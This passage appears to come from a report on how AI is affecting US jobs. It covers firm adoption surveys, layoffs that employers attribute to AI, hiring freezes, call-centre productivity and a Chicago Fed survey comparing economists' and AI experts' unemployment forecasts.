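Firms don't expect a sudden change in adoption either. In the Census survey, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months. Firms used to overestimate how fast adoption would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. TechInformed reported that their expectations were about right by late 2025.

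The pace after that is very uncertain. Adoption rose by about three percentage points in the first half of 2026, and at that rate about 45 percent of firms would use AI by May 2030. But Allen found that adoption, measured by the old question, grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. If it grew by 68 percent a year from the present 21 percent, nearly every firm would use AI by mid-2029. Growth usually slows well before everyone has a technology, so the second projection is too fast, but the survey can't rule out wide adoption before Amodei's deadline.

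### The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei has made one earlier forecast that depended on both capability and adoption. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Fortune later reported that the 90 percent figure had proved correct at Anthropic. At other software companies, AI was writing 25 to 40 percent of the code at the end of 2025, three months after the six-month deadline.

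Amodei was right about what the technology could do, because engineers at one company were doing it, but he was wrong about how soon other companies would follow. Adoption should be easy in the software industry, since programmers like new tools and can run a program to see whether it works. Law firms have these advantages to a lesser degree, so it would be surprising if they adopted the technology faster than software companies. Amodei's jobs forecast allows much more time, though.

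The forecast about code was also about how much of it AI would write, not how many programmers employers would need. Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and finding faults. If AI writes 90 percent of the code and nobody has to check it, the engineer saves 36 percent of the week. Checking the code reduces that saving, and the employer may use the time left to build more software.

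Demand for programmers held up in 2026. In May, Axios reported that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen more than 18 percent in a year, while openings of all kinds had fallen 4.3 percent. SIEPR found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. These totals can hide a shortage of jobs for beginners, since the payroll data show a large decline in employment among the youngest developers.

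Cost has become an obstacle too. Uber's chief technology officer used up the company's 2026 IT budget on AI in the first months of the year, and weeks later its chief operating officer said the expense was getting "harder to justify." Microsoft was cancelling some of its licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both companies had plenty of engineers willing to use AI, but doubts about whether the results were worth the cost slowed them down. Cheaper models could remove that obstacle faster than firms can reorganize, so the slow start in software may not be a good guide to 2028 or 2029.

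### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 (BenefitsPRO, 2025) and 142,393 in the same months of 2026 (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The totals for all reasons come from the firm's own summary by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the May figures come from CME Group (2026).

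| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 percent in a year. AI's share of all announced cuts rose even faster because other cuts fell by half, from about 1.1 million to 550,000. Government cuts alone fell by 92 percent. If employers had announced as many other cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 11 percent.

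US employers lay off or fire about 1.7 million people a month. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 percent of that total, though in May the share was a little over 2 percent. All the cuts in the Challenger count come to less than 4 percent of layoffs, because most employers never announce theirs, so the count would miss a small accounting firm that replaced two assistants with software.

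Monthly figures also depend heavily on a few big companies. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut the workforce that makes and distributes its products by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Blumenfeld reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan probably accounts for much of the November increase. But the jobs will disappear over several years, some through retirement, and many are in factories and warehouses, not the entry-level office work Amodei was talking about.

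Still, companies outside the technology industry now cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record, and Allstate was among the companies linking cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, as saying these companies were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done."

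### AI as an excuse

An employer that hired too many people in 2021 has an incentive to blame AI when it lays them off now, because investors may think better of a company that is automating than of one that misjudged demand. Sam Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were overstaffed anyway, according to headlines that SIEPR cites. Both men profit from AI and would prefer that the public not blame it for unemployment, but their explanation is plausible.

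In January 2026, the week Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos about 10 percent unemployment, some executives there also told Reuters that companies would use AI to excuse layoffs they had already planned. At the meeting, the accounting firm PwC published a survey in which 56 percent of chief executives said AI had neither raised their revenue nor lowered their costs. A company that has saved nothing with AI has probably not replaced many people with it. But the survey came before the rapid improvement in models during 2026, and the number of job cuts attributed to AI has more than doubled since 2025.

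AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's job. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in spring 2026, after projecting that it would invest at least $125 billion in AI that year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI "costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the cost. In such cases, people are still needed to do the work, and the employer might hire again once the spending slows.

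One way to tell these cases apart is to ask which tasks the software has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labor-data company Lightcast both say a layoff plan should specify the work AI changes. For example, an insurer that can say which claims its software now settles is more believable than one that only mentions AI in a restructuring press release.

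Counts based on employers' stated reasons can also miss layoffs that involved AI. Employers gave "restructuring" as the reason for 57,476 cuts from January to July 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and some of those reorganizations may have involved AI.

### Jobs that employers never advertise

A much larger error comes from jobs that employers decided never to fill, which layoff announcements leave out. The best running record of these decisions is the Beige Book, which the Federal Reserve compiles eight times a year from comments by businesses and other contacts in its twelve districts.

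In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's Beige Book reported that employers were limiting staff more through hiring freezes and attrition than through layoffs. A few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing workers "productive enough to curb new hiring" (quoted in Fortune's *The labor market feels so awful right now*). As of July 2026, contacts in the Atlanta district still expected no significant near-term staff reductions because of AI, according to CFI.co's *AI and the US Workforce* (2026). The September *Beige Book Report* (2026) mentioned both positive and negative effects of AI on demand for workers.

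The October edition went further. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in five of the twelve districts, some firms that had become more productive with AI had let staff numbers fall through attrition, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs. The title overstates the evidence, since some of these firms were only describing expectations and most districts saw little or no net change in employment. The next edition, in late November, again reported a slight rise in employment, according to trend's *Beige Book* (2026).

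The Beige Book doesn't show how many jobs are involved, and "some firms" in a district might be three or three hundred. But its contacts describe the mechanism that the payroll data suggest, and many of them aren't promoting a product or defending a share price when they talk to the Fed.

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that two workforce research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimate the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that most of the shortfall came from workers never being hired, rather than from layoffs.

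That shortfall is seven times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. AI did not cause all of it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring, and extending the pre-2020 trend also assumes that the labor force would keep growing at the same rate. They define white-collar work narrowly, covering about 32 million jobs. But if AI accounts for even a fifth of the gap, it has prevented more jobs than employers say they have cut because of it.

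Job postings show a smaller effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

When employers freeze hiring, people take longer to find work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed study, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. McCrory and SIEPR, by contrast, found no extra rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. The studies may disagree because they measure exposure differently, and neither result is settled until someone reconciles them.

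### Call centers

Customer service is one of the first places where large job losses should appear. The work is mostly text and speech, companies keep records of every conversation, and Acemoglu lists it among the most vulnerable occupations. In an early experiment, support staff in a large call center received an AI assistant. SIEPR reports that staff with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved by 30 percent, while the best agents got no faster and gave slightly worse answers.

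This may not be good news for beginners. If everyone is 15 percent more productive and customers don't call more often, the center needs 13 percent fewer people (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Quicker staff give customers little reason to call their bank more often, so demand is unlikely to make up the difference. Newer systems can also handle some conversations without an agent.

So far beginners have lost out, even though the assistant helped them most. Employment of the youngest customer service workers has dropped since late 2022, while employment of older ones has held roughly steady or grown, according to SIEPR. A call center that needs fewer agents can stop replacing those who leave, which shuts out newcomers first.

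## Surveys that asked both groups for forecasts

Amodei's and Goldman's unemployment forecasts differ by at least five percentage points. But when researchers asked economists and people who work on AI the same questions, the two groups' typical answers for 2030 differed by only 0.2 points.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed survey of this kind, published as the Chicago Fed working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals and 401 members of the public. They also recruited 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey and explained their reasoning in writing.

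Karger and colleagues combine the industry and policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts". Almost half of them work at think tanks and similar organizations, so the group is only a rough stand-in for AI builders.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents first estimated how likely each of three levels of AI capability was by the end of 2030. The percentages are group averages.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
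|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Make rapid advances in solar cells in automated labs; do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
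| Rapid | Outdo people at most mental and physical tasks; surpass all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation or technical difficulties could delay its use.

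Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent, and AI experts put it at 62 percent. The economists in this survey expect a mild effect on jobs, but not because they think AI is about to stall.

### What they expect for jobs

Respondents then forecast the economy, first given everything they believed about AI and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. For some questions they also gave a high figure, which they thought the true value had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. These are the median answers for the unemployment rate:

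| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 2030, high figure | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid, high figure | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 2050, if progress is rapid | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

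The economists also forecast 5.0 percent unemployment in 2030 if AI progress is slow, so the median economist expects AI to add at most about one percentage point to unemployment, and only if progress is rapid.

The AI experts forecast far lower unemployment than Amodei's 10 to 20 percent. Their median forecast for 2030 is less than half of his lowest figure, and even their high figure is below it. If progress is rapid, they expect 7 percent, but the middle half of their answers ran from 4.9 to 9.9 percent, so about a quarter of them expected roughly 10 percent or more. The bottom of Amodei's range therefore has some support among AI experts, but only in a scenario they gave a 16 percent chance. There is very little support for the top of his range, since even for 2050 under rapid progress, their median high figure was 15 percent.

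The survey also included forecasts for people aged 20 to 24, who are closer to the workers Amodei has in mind. For 2030, economists expected 9.5 percent of them to be unemployed, or 11 percent if progress is rapid. AI experts expected 9.2 percent, or 14 percent with rapid progress.

Neither group forecast a collapse in office work. Business and analytical occupations made up 20.4 percent of the labor force in 2025. Economists expected 21 percent in 2030, whether or not AI progress was rapid, while AI experts expected 19.6 percent if it was rapid. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared, the share would very likely fall further than either group expected, unless companies hired many more experienced staff.

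The forecasts of labor force participation are less reassuring. Economists expected 61.0 percent of adults to be in the labor force at the start of 2030, or 59.3 percent if progress is rapid. With 6 percent unemployment, the second figure would leave about 55.7 percent of adults with a job (0.593 × 0.94). Almost exactly the same share would have a job if participation did not change and unemployment rose to 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range. The difference is that, under rapid progress, economists expect many of the people without jobs to have stopped looking for work.

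Some of that decline would happen anyway, because the population is aging. The same calculation for slow progress gives 58.4 percent, so the difference between slow and rapid progress is about 2.7 percent of adults, or some 7 million people. (This combines the medians of two separate questions, so it is approximate.)

Economists expected labor force participation of 58.3 percent in 2050, or 55.0 percent if AI progress is rapid. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official projections, expects about 62 percent. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part in the decline by comparing scenarios. Participation falls from its early 2026 level of 62 percent by 2.8 points under slow progress and by 7 points under rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million because the calculation is rough.

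Amodei pairs high unemployment with economic growth of 5 to 10 percent a year. For 2025 to 2029, economists expected average growth of 2.5 percent, or 3.3 percent if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts expected 3.7 percent in the rapid case.

### Why such capable AI changes so little

Economists forecast 6 percent unemployment even if AI outdoes every paralegal and clerk at the same price or less, mainly because they expected AI to spread slowly. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, they cited electricity, automobiles and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an aging population.

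The economists surveyed expected slow adoption. Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35 percent of work hours in 2024. They expected that share to reach 10.1 percent in 2030, and only 24.2 percent if AI progress is rapid.

The dates in the questions probably lowered the 2030 forecasts too. Under the rapid scenario, AI might not reach its full abilities until the end of 2030, but the participation question is about the beginning of that year and the growth question ends in 2029. Employers would have had little or no time to use the most capable systems. The 2050 forecasts don't have this problem, and economists still expected only 6 percent unemployment.

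Economists mostly preferred modest policies, with 72 percent supporting retraining for displaced workers and 62 percent supporting more generous unemployment insurance that includes wage insurance, which Amodei has also called for. Only 37 percent supported a universal basic income, another of his proposals, compared with 48 percent of the public. The gap was much wider on a government job guarantee, which 14 percent of economists and 57 percent of the public supported.

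### How much of the disagreement is about AI itself

Two economists can disagree about unemployment in 2030 because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two causes by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

They fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, and combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Now suppose someone picks a scenario at random, according to the group's odds, then picks a forecaster, then draws an unemployment rate from that forecaster's distribution. Repeated many times, this gives a wide range of rates, for four reasons:

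| Reason the results vary | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 81.0% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| People disagree about what would happen in a given scenario | 15.3% | 14.0% | 25.3% | 30.5% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will occur | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| People disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

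Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between people. About 99 percent of economists' disagreement about 2030 (15.3 out of 15.5) is over the effects of AI, and the rest is over the odds of rapid progress.

The last row is so small partly because it equals the square of the extra unemployment that people expect from rapid progress, multiplied by the variance in the odds they give it. When people expect little extra unemployment, disagreement about those odds has little effect on their forecasts. If rapid progress adds 1 point to unemployment and people's odds typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the result is (1 × 0.1)² = 0.01, or about 0.2 percent of the total variance of 6.4 in the economists' forecasts for 2030. If the economists thought, as Amodei does, that very capable AI could add 10 points, the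 same differences in odds would contribute a hundred times as much variance.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI's progress. If one forecaster expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they may give different unemployment rates, and the calculation treats this as disagreement about AI's effects. That probably matters little here, since the economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030 is 5.0 percent in both scenarios.

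Respondents may also have pictured different technology when reading the same description. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues concede that this could make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, but they think the effect is small.

Forecasts also vary more within each group than between the two, so a person's group is a poor predictor of their forecast. The median forecasts for 2030 are 0.2 points apart, while the middle half of answers spans 1.3 points in each group. In forecasts that assume rapid progress, the medians are 1 point apart, and the middle half of answers spans 2.5 points among economists and 5 among AI experts.

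### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Tom Cunningham, the METR economist who objects to treating AI as a single shock, had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), he compared published forecasts and decided that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over how quickly it will spread or how well its services can replace human ones.

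Published forecasts are further apart than the survey answers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. Much of that range must come from differences in the technology people have in mind. Acemoglu's 2024 calculation covers software built on GPT-4-era models, while Korinek and Suh's covers machines that can do every task. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions, which removed much of the disagreement that Cunningham was measuring.

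Acemoglu's reported remark that no labor market would be left if AI came close to superintelligence also fits Cunningham's account. It suggests that he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming. The median economist in the survey, however, disagrees with Amodei about economics, and still expects 6 percent unemployment when told to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Cunningham's explanation therefore fits the most prominent people in the debate better, while the survey's better fits the many economists who rarely appear in it.

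### Who answered, and when

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI professionals, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, completed the survey. Removing those who did not meet the criteria left 121. People willing to spend eight hours on such questions may think differently from those who declined. The economists were younger and more often European than the group the researchers had invited, and only two of the 69 were well known. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region but had too few AI experts to do the same for theirs.

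The survey screens also prominently displayed past values of each statistic. Karger and colleagues suggest this may have kept respondents' forecasts too close to those values. If so, it would also have made the two groups' forecasts more similar.

The timing is a more obvious weakness. The survey closed in February 2026, seven months before the release of the first model to finish week-long tasks in METR's tests. In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI does only half of day-long freelance programming jobs. AI has probably already passed that scenario in programming, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work.

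A separate panel shows that opinions were shifting even then. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month, asked some of the same questions in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave it 23 percent, compared with 15. Some of the difference may come from who was on the panel. But the economists' forecasts for 2030 barely differed. Both groups expected 2.5 percent growth, and the panel's economists expected participation of 61.4 percent, compared with 61.0 in the main survey. The panel's 51 computer scientists were the most pessimistic, expecting participation of 57.4 percent in 2030 and 50 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid.

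The advances of late 2026 have probably raised the odds of rapid AI progress again, but that alone would not convince the typical respondent of Amodei's view. If every respondent became certain of rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 would rise from 5 to 6 percent, and the AI experts' from 4.8 to 7 percent. To reach 10 percent, both groups would also have to expect such AI to eliminate more jobs than they now think it would. Seeing AI replace many workers might persuade them, but higher AI test scores probably would not.

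### The "We Must Act Now" letter

In July 2026 economists appeared to move toward the builders' view, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed an open letter, "We Must Act Now". The first signers included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Forbes (2026) later reported close to 1,800 endorsements.

The letter begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It warns that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The possible results include "large-scale job displacement" and much higher living standards. The letter calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

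The letter contains no unemployment rate and no probabilities, and its only timeframe is the ten-year period in the first point. Because it says only that these things "may" or "could" happen, an economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance could sign it without changing any forecasts. The signatures show that many leading economists consider large job losses likely enough to prepare for, not that they expect them. A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

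Acemoglu signed, and told *The Washington Post* that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim 2026, *AI & Tech Brief*). That is about 16 million jobs, so one of the best-known skeptics now expects about as much displacement as Goldman, which estimated 15 million. He is less confident than Goldman that new jobs will make up for it. The same month, he wrote that AI might fully replace less than 5 percent of work. The two forecasts are compatible if many people lose jobs that AI can do only in part.

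The letter's organizers don't fit neatly into two camps either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists them as Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson of the payroll study, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Anton Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. Cunningham said they were "driving in the fog", though Fortune attributed the remark to Korinek. Korinek sounded surer of the direction, saying that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt and that AI might allow only a few years.

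### Why the public argument looks wider

Part of the gap comes from comparing what Amodei says could happen with what Goldman and the survey's respondents expect. An AI expert who expects 7 percent unemployment under rapid progress, and sees a 10 percent chance that it exceeds 10.8 percent, can truthfully tell a reporter that AI "could" push unemployment above 10 percent. The headline would resemble Amodei's prediction, although the expert's forecast is much milder.

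The people who speak in public are also unrepresentative of their groups. Karger and colleagues sampled industry research and engineering staff at random, whereas reporters quote chief executives. Ben Casselman of *The New York Times* wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and is very unsure what it would do, is less quotable than a chief executive or a dismissive economist.

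Software that replaces half of a company's junior staff is worth more than software that helps them, so a frightening forecast can also serve as advertising. Critics have accused Amodei of such "doom marketing". He replied in June 2026 that no doom was coming, but he stood by his figures.

The theory that job-loss forecasts are marketing explains less than it seems to, although repeating a forecast doesn't prove that it is sincere. Altman and Huang also profit when customers believe AI is powerful, yet they have played down the threat to jobs. Frightening the public also invites regulation, which a company mainly interested in sales would want to avoid. And Anthropic published McCrory's findings, which don't help sell AI as a replacement for workers. Commercial motives may affect how forcefully executives speak, but they don't reliably predict which forecast an executive will choose.

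Those who predict a mild effect have interests too. Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and banks earn fees from the companies that build it and the investors who fund it. Clients are easier to win if the change sounds profitable and manageable. Some academics, including Korinek and Restrepo, also have ties to AI companies, though they reached quite different conclusions about wages. Both camps have motives, so pointing them out does little to settle who is right.

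Professional habits probably matter more. Economists tend to extend the steady growth of the postwar decades and to prefer simple models based on observed data, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. These habits protect them from fads but also lead them to give little weight to abilities that no machine has yet shown. The data are not always consistent, either. Lichtenberg reported that Torsten Slok of Apollo compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

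AI builders are used to extrapolating from a different trend, the improvement in models every few months. They also work in software, where AI is most useful and colleagues adopt it soonest, so they can easily underestimate how long a hospital or an insurer will take to adopt it. In the survey, both groups looked at the same historical charts and spent hours explaining their numbers, which may be why their forecasts were so close.
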